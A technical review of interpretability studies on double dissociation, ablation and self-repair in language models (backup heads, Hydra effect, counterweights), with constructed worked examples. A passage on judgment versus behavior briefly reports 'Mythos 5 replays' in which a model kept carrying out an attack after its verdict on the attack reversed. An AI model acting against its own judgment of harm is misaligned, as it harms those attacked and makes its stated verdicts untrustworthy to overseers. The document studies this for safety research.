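Replacing the learned maps for motion and color with random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts reduced the average index from 0.26 to 0.0009. Training new maps on shuffled answers, which left nothing real to find, gave an average of 0.01. In an image model, a search separated the content of pictures from their artistic style but not from their category. That is the right result, since anything that identifies a particular picture of a 7 also identifies it as a 7.

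The controls show that the search fails in cases where it should, but they give less assurance about how far the maps distort the space. In one series of tests on the image model, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. Saha and colleagues report that the separation did not depend on these extreme maps, but anyone applying the method to judgment and behavior should give the condition number along with the index.

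Selection is a smaller concern. During training on the 11-task networks, the researchers checked each map every 100 rounds and kept the version that scored best on a rough measure of dissociation. They then calculated the index on 500 new trials per task, so the result doesn't depend on luck in the trials used for selection. The shuffled and random maps provide a baseline for how much dissociation searching alone can produce. Many reports of selected lesions in early networks lacked this comparison.

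### Grammar and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues also report that grammar and meaning occupy separable subspaces in three language models, the largest being GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. In the abstract, they describe this as a dissociation under ablation, but their evidence comes from retrieval. They did not test whether ablating either subspace impaired the models' performance on any language task.

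They trained the maps on sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words. Then they looked for the closest match to each new sentence, using one subspace at a time. In a good grammar subspace, the closest match should be the one sentence with the same structure among 70 paraphrases, and in a good meaning subspace, it should be the one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same structure.

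In GPT-2 XL, reordering the neurons gave neither subspace an advantage on its own kind of match. With a linear map, the meaning subspace found the structural match about 5 percent as often as the grammar subspace, and the grammar subspace found the paraphrase about 21 percent as often as the meaning subspace. A rotation separated the two subspaces less strongly.

These results show that the two kinds of information can be read out separately, but not that GPT-2 XL uses them separately, and the motion and color axes are a reason not to assume that it does. Saha and colleagues list testing behavior after ablation as a next step for their language and vision results. So far, their causal evidence for separate subspaces comes only from small recurrent networks.

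### Separate circuits

A subspace describes where information lies at one point in a model, while a circuit describes which heads and feed-forward blocks pass information to which others along the path from input to output. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) defines a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserves a model's performance when everything outside it is corrupted.

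They corrupt connections by interchange patching, with values from a similar input that has a different answer. They then measure how much of the original performance survives:

faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_intact − *m*_corrupted)

For example, a model might complete "First, there was one trult. Now, there are two" with "trults". Suppose its preference for "trults" over "trult" is 3.51 on this prompt, −2.41 on a corrupted prompt that calls for the singular, and 3.29 when only the circuit is uncorrupted. The circuit then recovers 5.70 of the 5.92 difference between the first two scores, so its faithfulness is 96 percent.

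Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 85 percent in five models of two to eight billion parameters. Five tasks tested formal language ability, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other tasks tested functional ability, which means using language to reason, keep track of a situation or recall a fact. Average circuit size ranged from 0.4 to 4.75 percent of a model's connections.

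The overlap score for two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The median score was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. The formal tasks therefore did not share one language system, although many neuroscientists believe they do in the human brain. The formal and functional circuits were not fully separate either. Two circuits of equal size with a score of 0.11 share about a fifth of their connections, and every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward blocks.

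Hanna and colleagues got a different result in a second comparison, when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits did somewhat better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the two groups. Grouping the tasks by which circuits could perform them put all the formal tasks together.

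One explanation is that a model has a pool of mechanisms for formal tasks and can often solve a task with more than one combination of them. Hanna and colleagues point out that this would be evidence against separate modules if a module must be both necessary and sufficient for its task.

Neither comparison fully tests whether one system can work with the other disabled. If two circuits share a fifth of their connections, removing that fifth might break both, or both might still work. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate one whole circuit, including the shared part, and test whether the model can still do the other circuit's task.

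### Different neurons for different subjects

The largest study of this kind, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found much clearer separation. It tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about the physical world, and social reasoning.

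Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For every feed-forward neuron, Han and colleagues calculated

importance = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the neuron's activity affects the model's preference for the right answer. They kept the top 0.1 percent of the neurons that favored the right answer on each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They then gave these neurons the values they would have on the alternative problem and tested the model on a different task.

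Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning, the domain that includes moral judgment. Some of the effect within domains comes from close variants of the same task, such as adding two numbers and adding three.

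Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain why their important neurons overlap. To test this, Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It solved both problems in 77 percent of the language pairs but in only 3 to 9 percent of the reasoning pairs. The overlap in its important neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from one another. Shared vocabulary alone therefore does not explain the finer divisions in the large models, where neuron overlap also matched the four domains better than several measures of prompt similarity did.

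Ablation can also miss neurons that a model needs if it replaces their activity with activity from a similar prompt. For example, neurons that handle grammar should have almost the same activity on "132 − 129 =" as on "130 − 129 =". Replacing one value with the other hardly changes them, so the model's arithmetic could be unaffected even if it depends on these neurons. The test only shows which neurons carry the difference between the two problems.

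Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with zero and mean ablation. Zeroing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on others, so these neurons still mattered mainly for language. But the main effects were much smaller than before. The loss on formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zero ablation and 8.0 with mean ablation. The model could still do most of its arithmetic without the neurons that mattered most for it, so those neurons were only part of the arithmetic system.

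Including more neurons weakened the separation. Ablating the top 5 percent of neurons in the same model, instead of the top 0.1 percent, lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains. Across all six models, an average of 14.1 percent of neurons were shared within domains and 10.2 percent across them. In relative terms, that gap is about as small as the one Hanna and colleagues found between the overlap among formal circuits and the overlap between formal and functional circuits. The two studies examined different parts of different models, but their results are compatible. The most important neurons for each subject can be distinct even when the larger mechanisms overlap a good deal.

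### Selecting units by their activity

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a method from brain imaging and got less consistent results. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the 1 percent of units whose activity differed most between the two. These units were coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not neurons inside the feed-forward blocks.

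Zeroing these units severely impaired language in all ten models. Mistral 7B, asked to continue "The quick brown fox", repeated the word "fool". Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units did much less harm.

To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected those whose activity differed between hard and easy arithmetic. Only three of ten models showed the expected result, a larger loss on harder mathematics problems from zeroing these units than from zeroing random ones. Zeroing the units selected for reasoning about other people's beliefs had a specific effect in four models. They also argued that language could not be dissociated from other abilities in these models, because a model that can't understand a question can't answer it on any topic.

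That conclusion seems to conflict with Han and colleagues, who ablated language neurons with little effect on reasoning. But the two groups disabled different parts of the model. A neuron that helps choose between "boy" and "boys" may be useless for physics, while a coordinate of the residual stream can affect every later component. Hanna and colleagues also suspect that AlKhamissi and colleagues' method selected outliers, units with activity up to 20 times that of others in the same layer. Zeroing such units can disrupt a model regardless of what they normally do.

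Comparisons with aphasia have a similar problem. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) presents lesioned models as a way to simulate the disorder. Roll and colleagues also reproduced some human-like aphasias but argue that researchers should look as carefully for differences from the human disorder as for similarities.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) gives an example of such a difference. Particular lesions in a model that handles text and images reproduced the complete error profiles of individual stroke patients. But the model produced far fewer formal paraphasias (substitutions of a similar-sounding word) than the patients who made mostly this kind of error. Even an exact match would be limited evidence about how the model is organized, because Plaut's network reproduced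 patients' reading errors without a separate system for each kind of word.

### The sense that judgment and behavior require

Two of Han and colleagues' social tasks require evaluative judgments. In one, the model has to say whether an act, such as letting a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake, is moral or immoral. If an ablation ruined these answers but left arithmetic intact, that would suggest that moral questions and arithmetic depend on different neurons. It would not show whether the model would still refuse to help someone frame a colleague. None of the 46 tasks measures that, because they all test whether the model can give the right answer to a problem.

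A model could have separate systems for different subjects without having separate systems for judgment and behavior, or vice versa. For example, a system devoted to morality could produce both the model's moral judgments and its refusals. Alternatively, one system could answer questions on any subject while another chooses actions. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to keep the subject the same and compare the model's judgment of a request with its response to that request.

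Judgment and behavior can count as separate systems if they use separate subspaces, even if they share neurons. In the two-neuron example, verdicts and actions used both neurons equally, yet removing the direction for one left the other intact.

Yet separate subspaces are too easy to find at the end of the model. After the last layer, the choice between "Yes" and "No" depends on one direction in the residual stream, and the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word of a reply depends on another. Unless the two directions are the same, some linear map will separate them. A researcher could therefore produce a double dissociation in almost any language model, even one that bases both outputs on a single assessment of harm. This was not possible in the recurrent networks, because they used the same output units for every task.

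The layer therefore matters as much as the kind of subspace. A researcher could look for two subspaces at each layer, ablate them one at a time, and measure whether the model's verdicts and actions still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If ablation can disrupt verdicts and actions separately in layers before the model has computed which requests are harmful, each has its own assessment of harm, and they count as separate systems here. If it can do so only in later layers, they share one assessment and have separate output stages.

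She would also need examples in which the correct verdict and the correct action differ. On an ordinary test they always match, so only the first and last rows of the two-neuron table occur. Neuron 2 is then always zero, neuron 1 predicts both outputs perfectly, and no search could find the two directions. Saha and colleagues avoided this problem in their language and vision experiments by using pairs of inputs that differed in one respect and matched in the other.

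The equivalent of a double dissociation here would be some pairs of prompts that change only the model's verdict and others that change only its action. The Mythos 5 replays provide the first kind, since a few clarifications reversed the model's verdict on the attack but did not stop the attack. An instruction not to attack changed what the model did, and might provide the second kind if the model's verdict stayed the same. Researchers could use both kinds of pair to test whether the harm and refusal directions found in other studies belong to separate systems or to successive stages of one system.

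## How transformers compensate for an ablated component

The argument from a double dissociation assumes that damage leaves the rest of a system working as before. This assumption often fails in transformers because later components compensate for part of what an ablation removes, an effect called self-repair. Researchers have studied self-repair since 2022 and still disagree about its cause. One view is that models contain backups that start working when something else fails. Another is that some components always work against each other, and an ablation removes one side.

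### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this task, which they called indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

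A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that carry out each step. Three "name mover" heads perform the last step by attending to the remaining name and copying it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's five top-scoring tokens in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

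Two other heads attend to the same name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Wang and colleagues then disabled all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name should come next but removes which name it should be. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, or about 0.18. Other heads in the last layers were now raising the logit of the right name. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers".

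Before the ablation, the eight heads behaved differently from one another, so they were not all inactive duplicates of the heads they replaced. Four closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended mostly to the first mention of the wrong name and copied it, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible for this compensation. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero at each training step, so a network that relied on any single part would often fail. During training, the model might therefore develop other parts that can take over when one is removed.

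### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and recorded the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. Then they ablated one entire attention layer or feed-forward block at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

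For each layer they compared the direct effect with the total effect. For most prompts and most layers the total effect was smaller. It should be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need. The two measures were also only weakly correlated except in the last layers, so a layer that looked important on one could look unimportant on the other.

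The difference came from changes in later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the top token's score, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Many late feed-forward blocks that had lowered the top token's score in the intact model also lowered it less after the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to show how each kind of change could hide the effect of an ablation. Let *u* be the input and *x* the output of the component to be ablated, which normally equals *u*. A later component responds with *f*, and the final output is

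*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

Setting *x* to zero leaves *y* unchanged under either of these rules:

- **Erasure:** *f* = −*x*
- **Self-repair:** *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise

Suppose *u* is 5. With erasure, the later component cancels the signal, so *y* is 5 − 5 = 0 before the ablation and 0 − 0 = 0 after it. With self-repair, the later component adds nothing until the ablation and then supplies the missing signal, so *y* is 5 + 0 = 5 before and 0 + 5 = 5 after. It can do this only because it has access to *u* by another route. In both cases, the ablated component has a direct effect of 5 and a total effect of 0.

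McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in the real model by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. At layer 23, the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92 percent of the variance in this total. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so ablating these layers still did some harm. Attention layers produced much of the compensation for ablations early in the model, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from feed-forward blocks that were erasing less.

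The relationship was roughly linear, so when a layer contributed twice as much on one prompt as on another, both the loss from ablating it and the compensation were about twice as large. This doesn't distinguish erasure, where compensation grows with *x*, from self-repair, where it grows with *u*, because *x* and *u* are equal in the intact model.

The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain its self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks components, and that this "natural dropout" favors robust models, but they offered no evidence for this. They also found self-repair odd because no one disables part of a model in normal use, so the ability to withstand it seems to waste parameters.

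### Single heads on ordinary text

An entire layer is a lot to remove, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of what a model reads. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and a million tokens from the collection it was trained on. They measured the compensation for each token as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

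where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In the earlier example of a head that contributed 0.5, the logit fell by only 0.2. A replacement output from unrelated text contributes almost nothing to the correct token, so ΔDE is about −0.5:

self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Self-repair can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, it would have been −0.3, meaning that later components had added to the damage. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

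Most heads strongly affect the prediction of the correct token on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 percent on which each head's direct effect was largest. Every model they tried partly compensated, on average, for the loss of many heads in the later layers. But when they plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M, the amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. For two of the heads, there was no clear relationship between how much the head contributed and how much the model lost without it.

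Sometimes the later changes overcorrected. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and self-repair is 0.7, ablating the head raises that logit by 0.2. Researchers would usually interpret this as evidence that the head had been lowering the logit, although its direct effect was to raise it.

### Rescaling and erasure

Part of this repair comes from the final normalization and requires no response from any attention head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual-stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Components that favor the same answer tend to push the vector in similar directions, so ablating one usually shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the vector has a larger effect on the logits.

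For a head with nothing after it except this normalization, Rushing and Nanda derived

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE

where *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. A 2 percent change in the divisor has repaired more than a third of the loss.

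In Pythia-160M, the heads and the feed-forward block of each layer work in parallel, so only normalization can compensate for a head in the last layer. The researchers ablated one such head and examined the tokens where it had mattered most. The normalization divisor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token. Keeping the divisor at its original value prevents this kind of repair.

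Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough. Many direct effects are close to zero, and dividing by them produces enormous percentages, so the researchers limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100 percent before averaging. An average of 30 percent could mean that rescaling repairs 30 percent of the loss on every token, or all of it on 30 percent of tokens and none on the rest.

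They also traced the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in entire feed-forward blocks to particular neurons. Suppose an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7*x*, leaving 0.3*x*. Ablating the first component also removes the second one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x* instead of *x*. The 0.7*x* difference counts as self-repair.

A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. After one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last feed-forward block, made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for compensation on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, but their changes mostly canceled out.

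Rushing and Nanda also found evidence for something closer to a spare component, which neither rescaling nor erasure involves. On ordinary text, the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small sometimes move names when nothing has been ablated. On the indirect object task, they also began to move names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. It seems that backup heads can move names but usually come too late in the model to be needed.

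This fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis. An early component signals that a name is needed, and the first head able to respond copies the name and cancels the signal. If that head is ablated, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. In support, Rushing and Nanda found heads that contribute less when a copy of their own output is added to their input, as though the work had already been done. Evidence against the hypothesis includes the finding that models do not seem to compensate when heads that continue repeated sequences of text are ablated. Because there were several partial explanations and self-repair varied so much between tokens, they concluded that it was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

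### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that certain components oppose an earlier signal whenever it is present, and that what looks like compensation is this opposition disappearing along with the signal. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't show how a component responds to a weaker signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal's strength.

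Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, labeled short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens, such as "True" and "true", minus the average for the wrong answer's tokens. In each model, giving one or two core neurons the activity they had on the partner statement lowered the score by 53 to 57 percent.

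The researchers then set the core to other values. If its activity is *a* on one statement and *a*′ on the partner, and *m* is the midpoint between them, its activity at dose λ is

*m* − (λ/2)(*a*′ − *a*)

Suppose a core neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activity at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which favors neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, the value for the opposite answer.

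Every kind of ablation corresponds to a dose. Interchange patching from the partner statement gives a dose of −1. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0. On the true statement this is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which makes the neuron's signal for "false" stronger than normal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference texts include equal numbers of true and false statements, but not for every pair. With a reference average of 3, the dose on this true statement would be −0.5. In resample ablation, the dose depends on which text the replacement comes from. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron by different methods may therefore unintentionally change its signal in very different ways.

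At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activity with the value it had on the partner statement, where they had changed the core by the same dose, and recorded how far the score fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they found that

contribution = own + γ × dose

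The first term, *own*, is what the component contributes when the core favors neither answer, so it depends on inputs other than the core. The slope γ describes how the component responds to the core. A component with a positive slope is called a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight.

One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an own term of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core is neutral, and almost nothing when the core has the opposite signal. Someone comparing the first two states might call the neuron a backup because its contribution rises by 0.40, but it lowers the right answer's score in both.

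Some counterweights support the right answer when the core's signal is reversed. On true statements, a neuron in layer 38 of the Gemma model contributes −1.42 in the intact model and +0.47 when the core's signal is reversed. The neuron opposes the core in both cases, but the reversed core pushes toward the wrong answer, so opposing it supports the right one.

The researchers chose which components to test from the models' weights alone, before running any doses. They picked neurons, and directions in the output of heads and feed-forward blocks, that strongly raised or lowered the logits of words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong". Of the 81 that came after a core neuron, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the remaining 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold. The proportion of counterweights might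 be quite different among components chosen another way.

Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes, meaning they responded to the core more strongly. The rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before ablation. However, the same alignment predicted the size of a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, so this evidence is not very specific to the slope.

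### A counterweight or a backup that switches on

Suppose a core neuron adds 2 to the score of the right answer, but making it neutral lowers the score by only 1. A counterweight that had been subtracting 1 and now subtracts nothing would explain this. So would a backup that had been adding nothing and now adds 1. Here is what each would contribute at different doses, if the backup switches on at a dose of 0.25:

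| Dose of the core's signal | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The contributions of a backup and a counterweight both rise by 1 when the core goes from intact to neutral, so an ablation that makes the core neutral can't distinguish them. The difference matters because a backup is a second mechanism that can supply the answer when the first is disabled, whereas a counterweight of this kind contributes nothing when the core is neutral. With a counterweight, whatever remains of the verdict comes from other components that were already contributing.

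Counterweights differ from backups in the intact model, where a counterweight lowers the right answer's score and a backup has no effect. Most of the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found did lower the score there, so those were not dormant.

Others are harder to classify. The fitted line for a neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an own term of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so the neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model, about 0.10 when the core is neutral and about 0.19 when the core carries the opposite signal. Ahmad and colleagues count this neuron as a counterweight because its slope is negative. They think it opposes the core even in the intact model, where input from elsewhere happens to balance the opposition. But the neuron also behaves as we would expect a backup to, contributing almost nothing while the core works and supporting the right answer when it doesn't.

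For components like this one, testing for a threshold requires intermediate doses. A backup with a threshold should stay at its resting level until the signal falls far enough, then jump. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran doses of +0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the new results with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range and explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. If all the components had switched on at the same dose on every prompt, the lines would have been much less accurate.

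A gradual backup remains possible. The new doses lay between the old ones, and a curve through the same three points predicted the results at them with about one-sixth of the line's weighted squared error. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows the response is smooth, but not that it is linear.

Averaging could also hide abrupt switches, because each point on a line is an average over several hundred pairs of statements. A backup might switch on abruptly for every statement, but at a different dose for each. If these thresholds were spread evenly between +1 and −1, the backup would be on for a quarter of the statements at a dose of +0.5, half at 0 and three quarters at −0.5, and the averages would form a straight line. Ruling this out would require measuring the response on individual statements at finely spaced doses.

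### Opposition in intact models

If compensation is mostly opposition that disappears, researchers should be able to find the opposition without ablating anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found it between whole layers. The paper measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to oppose the one just before it, with an average similarity of about −0.2. That is large for vectors of 4,096 numbers, because two random ones would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero.

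They also tested whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one. When they doubled the earlier layer's output in the next layer's input, the opposition grew stronger, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened almost in proportion.

But when Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier layer's output completely, the similarity often became positive, most strongly in the early layers. The next layer was now adding some of what was missing. If it only opposed the earlier layer's output, it should have added nothing in that direction once that output was gone. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a separate self-repair mechanism may be responsible, and they warn that removing a layer's entire output puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use.

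Ahmad and colleagues found no systematic opposition between neighboring layers in two model families, one of them GPT-2, so such opposition can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues discovered in GPT-2. Individual heads can still oppose each other when entire layers do not, and Ahmad and colleagues returned to the indirect object task to look for this. They used 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped, and treated two of the three name movers as the core. Of the ten heads from the published circuit that came later in the model, seven followed the law, all as counterweights.

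One of the two negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Earlier research had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are disabled. Five of the seven heads were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Much of the compensation in GPT-2 Small may therefore come from the negative name mover suppressing the correct name less, and the backup heads may play a smaller part than one would expect from their name.

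The other negative name mover did not fit the pattern at first, because its contribution fell and then rose as the researchers lowered the dose. When they also controlled the first negative name mover, the curve became nearly straight, which suggests that the second head had been responding to the core largely through the first. The last two of the ten heads, both backup name movers, showed no measurable response.

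### Where the dose law holds

The law describes doses between −1 and +1, the range between the core's normal values on the two statements. Beyond −1, most responses level off and the line predicts too large a change. Ordinary ablations often give doses outside this range. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation gives the two name movers in GPT-2 Small. The median was close to 0 for both, but the dose fell outside the range in 8 percent of the sentence pairs for one head and 40 percent for the other.

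The law also leaves out normalization. Ahmad and colleagues checked one counterweight in each of three models and found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5 percent of the change in its contribution. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30 percent, which is for a different quantity and a different intervention. Deleting a component's output usually shortens the residual-stream vector, while swapping one normal activity for another need not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling occurs after deletions. So even if they are right about counterweights, self-repair after an ordinary ablation has at least two causes.

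Outside GPT-2 Small, the evidence for the law comes from a single task, in which models judge statements "True" or "False". The results are therefore closer to a model's judgments than to its behavior, but those judgments were factual, not moral. The measurements also cover only the first token of the answer. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law applies when a model writes longer text, as it does when it refuses a request or works through a task on a server.

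## How compensation can hide or imitate a double dissociation

Because the four scores in the opening table reflect total effects, each one includes any self-repair:

score = intact score − contribution + repair

After ablation 1, behavior fell from 95 to 91, so contribution minus repair is 4 points. The ablated components may have contributed 4 points with no repair, or 40 points of which later components restored 36. Judgment fell from 95 to 58, a difference of 37 points. The ablated components may have contributed 37 points with no repair, or 60 points of which 23 were restored. They may even have contributed only 20 points, with a repair of −17, because later components sometimes do worse without their usual input. The same ambiguity applies to the second row, where judgment fell by 5 points and behavior by 40. Whether the systems are separate depends on the contributions, which can't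 be determined from these differences alone.

### A crossover produced by repair

In this constructed example, repair creates the whole double dissociation. Both tests are scored from 0 (guessing) to 100, and the intact model scores 90 on each. Components X and Y each contribute 40 points to judgment and 40 to behavior, and the other 10 points on each test come from elsewhere in the model. When a researcher removes X, later components restore 36 points of behavior but only 4 of judgment. When she removes Y, they restore 36 points of judgment but only 4 of behavior.

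| | Judgment | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 |
| X removed | 54 | 86 |
| Y removed | 86 | 54 |
| X removed, repair blocked | 50 | 50 |
| Y removed, repair blocked | 50 | 50 |

The second and third rows form a perfect crossover, although X and Y each contribute equally to both tasks. When repair is blocked, all four scores fall to 50 and the dissociation disappears. The crossover was evidence of task-specific components, but those components were two backups. One supports only behavior and takes over from X, and the other supports only judgment and takes over from Y. Chater's case of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit has the same structure.

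To block repair, a researcher records the outputs of the later components in the intact model and holds them at those values while ablating X. She should freeze only the components that compensate. Freezing everything after X would also freeze the components that normally pass on its signal, so if X affects the output through a later head, it would seem to contribute nothing.

The bottom two rows count against separate systems only if the compensating components are backups, which a single ablation can't establish. The 36 points of behavior could instead come from a counterweight that subtracts 36 points in the intact model because X adds 40. X's net contribution to behavior would then be only 4 points, and the score of 86 would describe its role correctly. Freezing the counterweight while ablating X would give a misleading score, because the counterweight would keep subtracting 36 points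 to offset a signal that was gone.

### Separate systems that show no deficit

Backups can also hide a real separation. In a second constructed example, judgment depends on component J, with J′ as its backup, and behavior depends on component B, with B′ as its backup. The two pairs share no components.

| Removed | Judgment | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 |
| J | 87 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 87 |
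| J and J′ | 15 | 90 |
| B and B′ | 90 | 15 |

Someone who ablated one component at a time would see almost no effect, and might conclude that neither J nor B matters much. If behavior had a backup but judgment did not, she would find a single dissociation, in which ablating J impaired judgment but no ablation impaired behavior.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this problem to an old one in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit the bottle a moment later. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, which is easier to uncover because a researcher who has found one cause can remove it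 and look for whatever takes its place. With overdetermination she has no first cause to start from, and may have to search over sets of components. Mueller also pointed out that nobody had yet found a clear case of overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of similar components usually add up, so that each makes some measurable difference.

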